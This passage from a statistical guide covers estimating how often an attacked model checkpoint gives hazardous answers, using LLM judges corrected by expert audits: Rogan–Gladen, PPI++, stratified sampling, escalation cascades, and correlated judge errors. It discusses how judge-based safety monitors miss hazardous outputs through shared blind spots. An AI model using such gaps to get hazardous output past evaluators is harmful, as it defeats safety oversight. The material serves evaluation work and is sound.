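| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.6 points | 2.7% to 9.2% |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 1.2 points | 3.1% to 8.0% |
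| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.9 points | 3.5% to 7.1% |

The intervals are calculated on the log-odds scale, as in Chen and colleagues' paper, to keep them between 0% and 100%. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, the log-odds interval is almost one percentage point higher than the one from Lee and colleagues' formula, although both use the same grades. All these intervals are approximate because the sample contains only 20 hazardous answers.

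### Reusing error rates on other answers

These results assume that the experts' sample comes from the answers whose hazard rate the evaluator wants to know. Because expert time is scarce, evaluators may want to measure the judge once and apply the result to later checkpoints. Lee and colleagues compare what must stay the same for each method to work.

Suppose the evaluator has audited the example's 10,000 answers and reuses that audit for a new checkpoint. The judge still has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The last two columns show the average estimate if none of the new answers are hazardous and if half are.

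| Method | What has to stay the same | None hazardous | Half hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' share from the old audit | Hazard rate | 5% | 5% |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | Average gap between judge and expert | 1.3% | 38.8% |
| Replacing judge grades with experts' findings | Share of flagged and of unflagged answers that is hazardous | 3.3% | 20.1% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | Sensitivity and specificity | 0% | 50% |

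Only the Rogan–Gladen correction gets both right. Lee and colleagues found the same in a simulation where the true rate was 50% in the new data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the old data. They argue that sensitivity and specificity plausibly carry over when the judge and its prompt are unchanged, and they prefer this correction despite its wider intervals.

But an unchanged judge can still have different error rates on different answers. In the earlier example of a checkpoint that had stopped refusing but had no dangerous knowledge, that difference alone produced a corrected hazard rate of 6.7%.

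Fiedler shows how bad the problem can get with real models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known correct answers. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final choice and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler used one third of the questions to measure the judges' error rates and the rest as the test.

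Gemma's true accuracy in biology was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. One judge, Mistral Large, recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The table shows each method's estimates from this judge's grades. "Own labels" means the method used correct labels for both models to measure the judge, and "Qwen's labels" means it measured the judge only on Qwen and applied the result to both models.

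| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge grades | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, own labels | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, own labels | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |
| True lead | 4.8 points | |

Correcting with borrowed error rates made the raw result worse and put the wrong model ahead with apparent confidence. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval excluded the true value. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the correction with borrowed rates, but split them between the two models.

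Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies every error. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, low enough to magnify errors substantially. The example's judge has a J of 0.75, so the correction would magnify errors much less.

This check can fail. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead. The J values for Mistral Large were 0.40 and 0.52, and the 95% interval for their difference included zero. The correction with borrowed error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6 points. PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true value. An evaluator who shares error rates between checkpoints therefore needs a positive reason to think they are alike, and should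 report where the rates came from.

PPI++ cannot avoid the problem by sharing an audit either. It would need a weight of 1/J to be right on average with labels from a different model, and Fiedler proves that this weight turns it into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

### How the methods did in tests

Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 answers, of which experts graded about 20, 100 or 200. The true rate ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 80%. For each combination, they generated 1,000 data sets and counted how often a 90% interval contained the true rate (its coverage).

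Intervals from the raw judge rate usually had coverage far below 90%. All the corrected methods came close to 90% or exceeded it. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were so wide that their coverage was often too high, and with only 20 expert grades the Rogan–Gladen estimate was noticeably biased. PPI++ gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than those from basic prediction-powered inference. With the weakest judge, at 60% on both measures, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

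They then used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Claude Opus 4 faced three other models in 414 to 494 comparisons each, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. The team used people's votes for a random 10% of comparisons and hid the rest. Over 1,000 random splits, the PPI++ and maximum likelihood intervals contained the true win rate close to 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide and so ruled out little.

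The better methods gained little from the judges here. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges added so little because J was only between 0.14 and 0.46 in these comparisons. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit for the Rogan–Gladen correction. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to make the correction more precise than human votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Grading against a detailed rubric may also be easier than predicting people's preferences, but evaluators would have to check this on their own answers.

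Lee and colleagues report that the Rogan–Gladen interval had coverage close to 95% in their own simulations, at true rates from 0% to 100%. The simulated judge had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and graded 1,000 answers. They always measured the judge on 100 answers of each kind, so their result is weak evidence about coverage in an audit that finds only 20 hazardous answers.

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true difference was 5 points. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ stayed close to its intended 95% coverage even when the judges were poor. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates fell short of that coverage even when the judges were moderately good. When the judge's J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the correction did worse than the raw judge grades.

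A correction can also make an estimate less accurate without any borrowing. As Fiedler notes, Greiner showed in 2003 that the Rogan–Gladen estimate can have a larger mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) than the uncorrected one. In the example, this would happen at a hazard rate of 15%, where the raw judge rate would be 1.25 points too high and the corrected rate would have a standard error of 1.8 points. But an evaluator would need to know already that the hazard rate was near 15% to take advantage of this.

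### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

With few expert grades, estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity can take implausible values by chance and distort the estimated hazard rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of maximum likelihood that prevents this. It finds the most likely combination of hazard rate and error rates while keeping the error rates within set limits.

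To set limits on each error rate, the method starts by treating all values as equally likely, updates this with the expert grades and keeps the central 75% of the resulting distribution. In an average audit of 400 answers from the example, sensitivity would have to lie between 67% and 87%, and specificity between about 93.4% and 96.0%. More expert grades would narrow these limits.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets. For the Jigsaw collection of online comments, they estimated how often a small model misclassified comments as toxic or harmless. For SafeRLHF, a set of model answers with human safety labels, they estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers. On both, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which reduces the typical size of an error by about 5%. A version that treats answers separately according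 to the judge's confidence reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method, mostly when labels were scarce.

These gains are useful and require no extra labels, but the main experiments compare only the estimates' averages, variances and mean squared errors, so they do not show whether intervals would have the right coverage. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that their theoretical analysis does not cover using the same expert grades for both the limits and the estimate.

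Their analysis also covers a simpler case in which the evaluator fixes the error rates at single values, perhaps from an earlier audit. In the example, fixing them at the correct values would reduce the standard error from 0.9 to about 0.4 points. But if the evaluator fixed specificity at 93% instead of the correct 95%, the estimate would settle at 2.9%, because the 9,600 judge grades outweigh the 400 correct expert grades. Fixing specificity would make the estimate less accurate if the value were wrong by more than about 0.7 points. The audit can measure specificity only to within about two points, which is not precise enough to justify fixing it.

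Random error shrinks as the numbers of judge and expert grades both increase, but the error from a wrong fixed value remains. Shen and colleagues therefore expect fixed values to help mainly with small samples and ordinary maximum likelihood to work better with larger ones. They also point out that the false-alarm rate is the more important one to get right when failures are rare.

### When experts find very few hazardous answers

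These tests leave it unclear how the methods would perform in a small audit at a hazard rate of 5%. Chen and colleagues' simulations go no lower than 10%, and Shen and colleagues' main simulations use rates between 40% and 60%. Shen and colleagues warn that their method, too, has little information to work with when the expert sample contains few answers of the rarer kind.

The number of hazardous answers in the sample matters more than its total size. The UK institute usually checks 50 answers. In random samples of that size from the example, experts find only two or three hazardous answers on average, and 8% of samples contain none. Those samples provide no estimate of the judge's sensitivity, which the Rogan–Gladen correction requires. Lee and colleagues' adjustment adds one caught hazard and one missed hazard, so it would still give a sensitivity of 50%, but that figure would not reflect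 the judge's performance. In about another 9% of samples, the judge's false-alarm rate looks higher than its raw rate, which makes the corrected hazard rate negative. Software usually reports this as 0%, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the attacks failed.

PPI++ avoids this failure, but its weight depends on the same two or three hazardous answers. If the experts find none, the best weight appears to be zero, and the method returns the experts' estimate of 0%. Bootstrapped intervals like Fiedler's would also contain only 0%.

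With so few hazardous answers, the safest interval is an exact one based only on the expert grades, calculated from the probability of each possible count rather than an approximation. If experts mark 2 of 50 random answers as hazardous, the exact 95% interval is 0.5% to 13.7%. If they mark none, the hazard rate could still be about 6%. Both results are compatible with the true rate of 5%. The first is also compatible with the raw judge rate of 8.75%, so that result would not show that the judge flags too many answers. If experts mark 20 of 400 answers as hazardous, the exact interval is 3.1% to 7.6%, which excludes the judge's rate.

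## How to divide expert gradings and how many they save

The standard errors so far assume that every answer has the same chance of going to an expert. With 400 gradings, experts then find about 20 hazardous answers, and the whole estimate depends on those 20. The evaluator can get a more precise estimate from the same expert time by deciding in advance how many flagged and unflagged answers to send to experts.

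Statisticians call such groups strata. The evaluator draws a random sample from each stratum, has experts grade it, and weights the results by stratum size, as in the Begg–Greenes correction. In the invented example, the weights are 0.0875 for flagged answers and 0.9125 for unflagged ones. Any split of the 400 gradings that includes both strata gives the right rate on average, but the split affects how far off a single audit is likely to be.

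### Neyman's rule

Experts learn most per grading where their grades vary most. Score a hazardous answer as 1 and a harmless one as 0. If a share *p* of a stratum is hazardous, the spread (standard deviation) of its grades is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is 0.498 among flagged answers, almost the maximum of 0.5, and 0.104 among unflagged ones. With *n*₁ flagged and *n*₂ unflagged gradings,

variance of the hazard rate = (0.0875 × 0.498)²/*n*₁ + (0.9125 × 0.104)²/*n*₂.

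At the best split, one more grading would reduce the variance by the same amount in either stratum. Otherwise, the evaluator could reduce it further by moving a grading from one stratum to the other. Neyman allocation achieves this by making the number of gradings in each stratum proportional to its size times its spread. That product is about 436 for the flagged answers and 950 for the unflagged ones, so they get 126 and 274 gradings. More than two thirds of the expert time goes to the unflagged answers. Few of them are hazardous, but there are ten times as many as flagged answers, so a small error in their hazardous share changes the estimated total a lot.

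| Division of 400 gradings | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error | Effective number of gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 35 | about 365 | 1.09 points | 400 |
| Proportional to stratum size | 35 | 365 | 0.89 points | 600 |
| Neyman's rule | 126 | 274 | 0.69 points | 990 |
| Mostly flagged answers | 300 | 100 | 0.98 points | 490 |

The effective number is how many simple random gradings would give the same standard error. Matching 400 random gradings, which take 33 hours of expert time, requires about 266 gradings (22 hours) with proportional strata or 162 (13.5 hours) with Neyman's rule. The last row is the split from the Begg–Greenes example. It finds many more hazardous answers than the proportional split but estimates the hazard rate less precisely.

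The best split depends on the judge's error rates but not on the hazard rate. The flagged stratum's share of the gradings is proportional to √(sensitivity × (1 − specificity)) and the unflagged stratum's to √((1 − sensitivity) × specificity). If the judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the best split of 400 gradings is therefore 126 flagged answers and 274 unflagged ones, whether 1% or 50% of all answers are hazardous.

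Dividing the answers into more strata can save more expert gradings. Suppose, as before, that half of the 9,500 harmless answers are refusals, which the judge never flags. If the evaluator can identify the refusals reliably and leave them out of the expert sample, 160 gradings go to flagged answers and 240 to unflagged attempts, and these 400 gradings give an estimate as precise as 1,600 gradings of randomly chosen answers would. A non-specialist could check a sample of the supposed refusals.

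Unequal sampling also magnifies the experts' mistakes. Each unflagged answer that an expert marks as hazardous now represents 33 answers, or a third of a percentage point. At the expert error rates assumed earlier, 274 unflagged gradings would produce about five such marks, half of them wrong. A second expert can recheck all five in under half an hour.

### What correction adds to a stratified sample

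Proportional stratification gives the same standard error as PPI++, about 0.9 points, because both use the same information. A random sample may contain too many flagged answers, which stratification prevents and PPI++ corrects for afterwards. If the strata are "flagged" and "unflagged", also applying PPI++ doesn't reduce the error further, because all answers in a stratum have the same judge grade.

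When a judge gives finer scores, some variation remains within each stratum, and a correction could use it. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much this helps on four collections of answers that people had already graded in full. AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017) record which of two answers people preferred. Mistral and Qwen models judged these pairs. The fourth collection, AttributedQA, contains 19 systems' answers to the same 1,000 questions. It records whether the cited evidence supports each answer and comes with automatic scores.

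The team hid the human grades, used each method to choose a quarter of them to reveal, and compared the resulting estimate with the result from all the grades. Their reference method was to sort answers into ten strata by judge score, sample each stratum in proportion to its size, and take the weighted average of the human grades. Sampling without score strata gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher on the preference data, and often more than twice as high on AttributedQA. The advantage of stratifying disappeared when the team shuffled the scores, so it came from the information in the scores.

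With score strata, correction added very little. Even the best linear correction, which required all the human grades to calculate, reduced mean squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. A cautious correction fitted to the sampled grades alone did between 2.5% better and 0.5% worse than the reference. Without score strata, three calibration methods had reduced the error on the preference data by 3.5% to 38%.

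Fisch and colleagues' stratified prediction-powered inference (2024) divides answers into strata and lets the judge's weight in the estimate differ between them, which should help if the judge is reliable on some kinds of answers and poor on others. But the evaluator has to estimate each weight from a few expert grades. When Liu and colleagues fitted a separate weight for every stratum, mean squared error on the preference data rose by 3% to 9%. Limiting the weights to between 0 and 1 removed nearly all of this increase, but still gave almost no gain over the plain stratified average.

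Uneven judge quality may also explain why PPI++ often helps less than its theory suggests. Xu and Sun (2026) show in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* that a judge's useful and misleading grades can cancel out, in which case the best single weight for all of them is zero. They propose using the judge only where its grades are informative.

### The factor-of-two limit

How much could a better correction method save? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit for yes-or-no grades and simple random samples. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's and the experts' grades. However many answers the judge grades, no unbiased method can raise the effective number of expert gradings above

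number of expert gradings / (1 − ρ²).

In the example ρ² is 0.335, so 400 gradings can do the work of about 600 at most. Proportional strata already achieve this.

They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's rate of agreement with the true grades is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's own score. In that case, the judge can at most double the effective number of gradings. For multiple-choice questions with two options, the condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. This is usually the case when an older judge grades a new, stronger model.

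The limit can apply even when the judge is more capable than the tested model, as may well be the case with an attacked open-weight model. In a hazard evaluation, the tested model's "score" is the share of its answers that are harmless, which is 95% in the example. The judge agrees with the experts on only 94.25% of answers, so the condition holds. The limit depends on whether the judge agrees with the experts more often than one that gives every answer the more common grade.

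| Hazard rate | Judge's agreement | Agreement from always giving the commoner grade | Effective gradings, proportional strata | Effective gradings, Neyman's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.85% | 99% | 450 | 990 |
| 5% | 94.25% | 95% | 600 | 990 |
| 20% | 92% | 80% | 910 | 990 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 940 | 990 |

The condition fails in the last two rows, where the judge slightly more than doubles the value of the gradings. A judge with fewer errors can also exceed the limit. If a judge makes only a fraction ε as many errors as the tested model, the ceiling for prediction-powered inference rises from 2 to 2/ε. If the example's judge had a specificity of 99%, it would disagree with the experts on 1.95% of answers, so ε would be 0.39 and the ceiling about 5. The actual factor would be 2.7, so 400 gradings would be worth about 1,080.

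Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the best possible savings factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers from MT-Bench, the best possible factor was below two for all six models tested. They also report that in earlier studies of prediction-powered inference, the gain rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

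Neyman's rule reaches a factor of 2.5 in the example. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that every answer is equally likely to be selected, because the gain comes from selecting more useful answers for the experts to grade. The limit still applies to any correction within a single stratum. Dorner and colleagues checked this on MMLU's 57 subjects, treating each as a stratum. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor stayed below two in every subject. When a Claude model judged the weaker GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in only six subjects.

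An evaluator could also get past the limit by assuming the judge's error rates are already known, since the theorem covers only unbiased methods that learn about the judge from the current expert grades. But as the previous section showed, an error of two percentage points in the assumed specificity is then enough to ruin the estimate.

### Guessing the spread

Neyman's rule requires an estimate of the judge's error rates, which are part of what the audit is meant to measure, but a rough guess is enough. The table shows the effect of assuming the correct specificity of 95% but the wrong sensitivity, when the true sensitivity is 80%.

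| Assumed sensitivity | Flagged | Unflagged | Effective number of gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 325 | 890 |
| 80% (correct) | 126 | 274 | 990 |
| 95% | 200 | 200 | 870 |
| 99.5% | 306 | 94 | 460 |
| 100% | 400 | 0 | No valid estimate |

Trusting the judge too much does the most damage. An evaluator who assumes the judge misses nothing will have experts grade only flagged answers, which is the same as flag-only review.

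The judge's own scores can cause the same mistake. A score of 0.99 suggests that an expert would almost certainly agree, so the evaluator expects little spread among answers with such scores and samples few of them. When Liu and colleagues divided gradings this way on AttributedQA, mean squared error fell for 13 of the 19 systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

The best result came from a system whose human grades did not vary within any of the five lowest-scoring strata, so gradings there were wasted. In the worst case, the top stratum had scores close to 1, but people found only 77% of its answers supported by the evidence. The rule cut that stratum from 25 gradings to 5, even though they were needed there. Making the scores more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 comparisons, and making them less extreme reduced it in 20.

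If the spreads had been known exactly, unequal allocation would have reduced mean squared error by 1% to 3% on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, and by 8% to 69% on AttributedQA. In the invented example, Neyman's rule reduces mean squared error by 39% compared with proportional allocation. When hazards are rare, the spread differs greatly between flagged and unflagged answers, so unequal allocation can reduce error more than it can on ordinary preference data.

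Using the judge's scores to divide the unflagged answers also risks a larger loss of precision. Suppose the scores divide the 9,125 unflagged answers into 1,000 doubtful ones, of which 70 are hazardous, and 8,125 apparently clear ones, of which 30 are hazardous. The ideal split of 400 gradings is 147 flagged, 86 doubtful and 167 clear answers, which is as precise as about 1,360 random gradings. But if the scores put the hazard rate among clear answers at only one in 100,000, the rule assigns just 14 gradings to that stratum, and the audit is only as precise as about 260 random gradings. In 19 of 20 such audits, experts would find no hazards among the clear answers, and the estimate would average 4.7%. In the others, a single hazard found there would add 5.8 percentage points to the estimate.

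The evaluator can prevent this with little loss of efficiency by assuming that at least 1% of every stratum is hazardous. The split then becomes 116, 68 and 216, and those 400 gradings are still equivalent to about 1,280 random ones.

### Whether to pay for a pilot

The evaluator could instead spend part of the budget on a pilot and use the results to divide the rest. Suppose experts first grade 80 answers, 7 flagged and 73 unflagged. There is a 45% chance that they find no misses. If they find none, the estimated spread among unflagged answers is zero, and Neyman's rule, applied literally, assigns all 320 remaining gradings to flagged answers. The final estimate would be about 4%, and the usual formula would give a 95% interval of 3.5% to 4.5%, which excludes the true rate.

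Liu and colleagues tested pilots that used about a fifth of the budget. Their rule reduced the differences between estimated spreads and reverted to sampling in proportion to stratum size if any estimate was zero. They then averaged all the pilot and later human grades in each stratum. Compared with proportional sampling, this reduced mean squared error for 14 of the 19 AttributedQA systems but brought no clear gain on the preference data. For all 19 systems, allocating the later gradings using only the automatic scores did better than using the pilot results.

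Averaging the two divisions did better still for 17 of the 19, cutting mean squared error by a median of 7% compared with using the scores alone. But it helped in only one of eight comparisons on preference data.

Part of the difficulty is that the pilot grades are used both to decide how many more answers experts grade in a stratum and to estimate that stratum's average. The pilot grades therefore affect their own weight in the average, which biased some estimates by up to 1.8 percentage points. The team also tried two unbiased ways of combining the grades, but on AttributedQA one never beat proportional sampling and the other beat it for only one system.

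In the invented example, a pilot would help little. Any guess at the sensitivity between 50% and 95% already makes 400 gradings equivalent to at least 870, and knowing the sensitivity exactly would raise that to 990. Expert grades from earlier audits of similar models could provide such a guess without using any of the budget.

### Intervals and rankings

A method can have a smaller average error and still produce confidence intervals that miss the true value too often. In Liu and colleagues' pilot experiments on AttributedQA, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. Averaging the pilot-based and score-based divisions raised this to between 88% and 94%. Bias was one cause of the shortfall, but intervals from one of the unbiased methods also contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. That method's variance estimates were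 right on average only because a few very high estimates offset typical ones that were far too low.

Few gradings per stratum can cause this even without a pilot. For one AttributedQA system with 100 gradings, fixed quotas based on the scores gave intervals that contained the true value only 86% of the time. The same problem can occur in the invented example. When experts grade 274 unflagged answers, they find three misses on average, but in about 5% of audits they find none. The usual formula then gives an interval of roughly 3.2% to 4.8%. The rule of three reflects the uncertainty better, since finding no hazards among 274 answers is compatible with about 100 misses among all 9,125.

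Evaluators who want to rank systems also need to test how well a design ranks them. With 250 gradings for each AttributedQA system, quotas based on the automatic scores made most systems' estimates more accurate, but identified the best system in only 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. With 100 gradings per system, the rates were 85.8% and 89.9%.

The score-based quotas happened to work badly for the best system, raising its mean squared error by 51%. Grading the same questions for every system lets shared sampling errors partly cancel when two systems are compared, and the quotas weakened this advantage too. A division of gradings that gives a precise overall hazard rate can therefore be poor for finding the attack that restored the most dangerous knowledge.

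## Sending disagreements and borderline cases to experts

In random audits, experts spend most of their time on answers the judge has already graded correctly. In the invented example, experts who grade 400 random answers correct only 23 of the judge's grades. Escalation is meant to find more mistakes in the same time by sending experts the answers on which a judge seems unsure or several judges disagree. This works only if judges are wrong more often on those answers. Even then, experts never see the mistakes judges make when they seem sure and agree.

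### Signs that a grade may be wrong

The easiest way to spot a borderline case is to look for a score close to the cut-off. If a judge scores plans from 0 to 10 and 5 counts as feasible, the evaluator can send every 4 and 5 to an expert. But the score doesn't show how reliable the judge's rating is. A judge that accepts a generic DNA vector where the rubric requires a specific one may give the plan an 8, and this rule would not send that plan to an expert.

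An evaluator can measure a model judge's confidence by reading the probability the judge assigned to its grade, asking it to rate its confidence, or running it several times and counting how often it gives the same grade. The evaluator can also have different judges grade the same answer and send the answer to an expert when they disagree.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested two measures of GPT-4-turbo's confidence, the probability it assigned to its verdict and the confidence it stated, as it predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Each measure was scored by how often a random correct verdict came with more confidence than a random wrong one, where 50% is chance. Stated confidence scored 55% and assigned probability 64%. Both were also far too high, with an average gap of about 22 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. In a third method,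 the team showed the model a few of one person's past choices, asked it to predict that person's verdict, and averaged over five people. This scored 72% and cut the gap to under 10 points.

Newer systems have the same weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two models that return a probability for each permitted grade and write no explanation. The same measure ranged from 57% to 78% on six sets of human-graded texts and was about 50% on a seventh set, of learners' essays.

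Grading the same answer repeatedly can expose a model judge's random errors, but a judge that misreads the rubric the same way every time will still look certain. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade pupils' short science answers ten times each and withheld the grade unless enough runs agreed. When just over half had to agree, 98.2% of the grades were kept and 77.4% of those were right. When all ten had to agree, 85.6% were kept and 81.1% were right. These figures imply that the extra grades withheld by the stricter rule were right only about half the time, so inconsistency is a warning sign. But they also imply that nearly three quarters of the judge's errors were in grades on which all ten runs agreed.

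With five possible grades, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1%, but the share of grades kept fell from 92.8% to 54%, so experts would have to grade almost half of the answers.

### A cascade with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues let a judge's verdict stand only above a confidence threshold that they set using human labels. The user chooses a limit on how often the judge may disagree with people, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance of breaking that limit, which could also be 10%. The procedure then works as follows:

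1. People label a random sample of cases, usually 500. The judge grades the same cases and gives its confidence in each verdict.
2. Starting from a very high threshold, the evaluator counts the disagreements among cases above it and calculates an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate.
3. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step while that upper limit stays below 10%, and keeps the last threshold that passes.
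4. On new cases, verdicts above the threshold stand. The others go to a stronger judge, whose threshold the evaluator has set using only the labelled cases that the weaker judge passed on.

If no judge is confident enough about a case, it stays ungraded, and in a hazard evaluation it would go to experts. The upper limit in the second step allows for luck in the sample. With a single judge and 200 labelled cases above the threshold, 20 disagreements would be exactly 10%, but the threshold passes only with 14 or fewer. A cascade of several judges divides the acceptable chance of failure among them.

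In one test, the team used votes from Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with people on about 78% of cases. They set a target of 85% agreement for a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. The cascade graded 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The team met the target in only 0.1% of splits when they took GPT-4-turbo's confidence at face value, and in 54% when they used the observed disagreement rate without a margin.

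The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases come from the same source as the new ones. When the team broke this assumption by labelling answers from one group of chatbots and testing on another, the cascade still met the target in 91% of splits but graded only 55% of cases. However, an attack that stops a model from refusing could change its answers more than switching between ordinary chatbots does.

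The guarantee limits only the overall rate of disagreement, which is a bigger problem for hazard evaluations. The example's judge agrees with experts on 94.25% of answers, so it would meet a 10% limit without any threshold, as would a judge that never flags anything. No answers would go to experts, and all 100 of the example judge's misses would go uncorrected.

The evaluator could set a separate limit for unflagged answers, 1.1% of which are hazardous. But to show with 90% confidence that the hazardous share is below 0.55% among those that keep their model grades, experts would have to grade about 420 of them and find no hazards. That would exceed the budget of 400 before experts read any uncertain answers.

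The cases that the cascade leaves ungraded also tend to be hard for people. In Jung and colleagues' study, an average of 82% of annotators chose the majority verdict on these cases, compared with 90% on the others. One expert's grade is therefore less reliable on escalated answers than on typical ones, and a second opinion is more useful.

### Mistakes that judges share

A second judge could help catch confident mistakes. Suppose it has the same 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity as the first, and their errors are independent. Each judge misses 100 of the 500 hazardous answers, but only 20 get past both. They disagree on 160 hazardous answers and about 900 harmless ones, and exactly one judge is wrong in each case. Experts would need 89 hours to read all of these roughly 1,060 answers, but the budget covers 33 hours, enough for about 400. If they read a random 400, they would correct about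 200 of the first judge's grades.

Now suppose the two judges share a blind spot that covers 15% of hazardous answers, perhaps because the rubric hardly mentions them. Both judges then miss all 75 of these answers, plus one or two others by chance. Neither judge is less accurate than before, but experts who read only disagreements would never see these 75.

The evidence suggests that judges share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had ten judges built from five open-weight models choose the better of two answers, then compared their choices with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always err together. By the paper's measure, the ten judges gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

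Better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 92% of comparisons of the same kind, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of answer pairs for safety research, the correlation was 0.60. A majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time there, compared with an average of 71% for the individual judges.

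The table applies the two main correlations to a pair of judges in the invented example, assuming the same correlation among hazardous answers as among harmless ones. The last column shows the hazard rate if experts settle every disagreement and the evaluator accepts every grade on which the judges agree.

| Correlation of errors | Hazardous answers both miss | Disagreements | Share of each judge's errors found there | Resulting hazard rate |
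|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,062 | 92% | 5.0% |
| 0.21 | 37 | 839 | 73% | 5.8% |
| 0.56 | 65 | 468 | 41% | 7.1% |

Errors are concentrated in the cases where judges disagree only if the judges are fairly independent. At a correlation of 0.56, most of each judge's errors are in cases where both judges agree. The judges also disagree less often, which makes them look more reliable and brings the expert workload close to the budget, but the estimated hazard rate is further from the true 5%. The estimate is too high because both judges flag the same 276 safe outputs as hazardous, while both miss only 65 hazardous ones.

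Choosing judges from different providers may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier judges from different providers had about the same error correlation as judges from a single provider. Pairing a frontier judge with an open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the weaker judge also made many more errors, so experts would spend much of their time rejecting its mistakes.

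In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern outside grading. They compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When the team used one model's answers to mark the others, models less accurate than the marker scored too high because wrong answers they shared with it counted as correct. For the same reason, several judges could falsely flag an attacked checkpoint's output if it repeats a common misconception.

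Confidence does not reliably separate shared errors from correct grades. Rao and Callison-Burch had three inexpensive language models grade the items behind Jev's 84 most confident errors. In 96% of cases, the models gave the same wrong grade, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Among all of Jev's errors, the other judges most often repeated the ones Jev was most confident about, so a cascade would accept these grades without expert review.

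Some of these "errors" may come from disputable labels. Among items graded by several people, 62 of the 72 confident errors were on items the graders disagreed about. Neither study tested expert grades of hazardous answers, so the correlations could be different there. Still, a shared rubric is another reason for judges to make the same mistakes.

This helps explain why cascades of models often save money without improving accuracy much. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main tests, a cascade that began with Jev could match the best language model at less than half its cost on seven of nine datasets. But even with thresholds chosen on the test data, no cascade that began with Jev and fell back on an inexpensive model beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. An expert is a better fallback than another model because experts can correct mistakes that the models share, but only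 in the answers that reach them.

### What escalated answers cannot measure

A judge looks much less accurate than it is when measured only on escalated answers. When two equally accurate judges disagree on a yes-or-no grade, one of them is wrong, so each agrees with the expert on half of the escalated answers, however accurate they both are. In the example, a judge that agrees with experts on 94.25% of all answers would appear to have a sensitivity and a specificity of 50%.

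The hazard rate among escalated answers also overstates the rate in the full set. About 15% of the disagreements are hazardous at all three correlations in the table, which is three times the true rate. As with flag-only review, reweighting cannot fix this because some answers had no chance of going to an expert.

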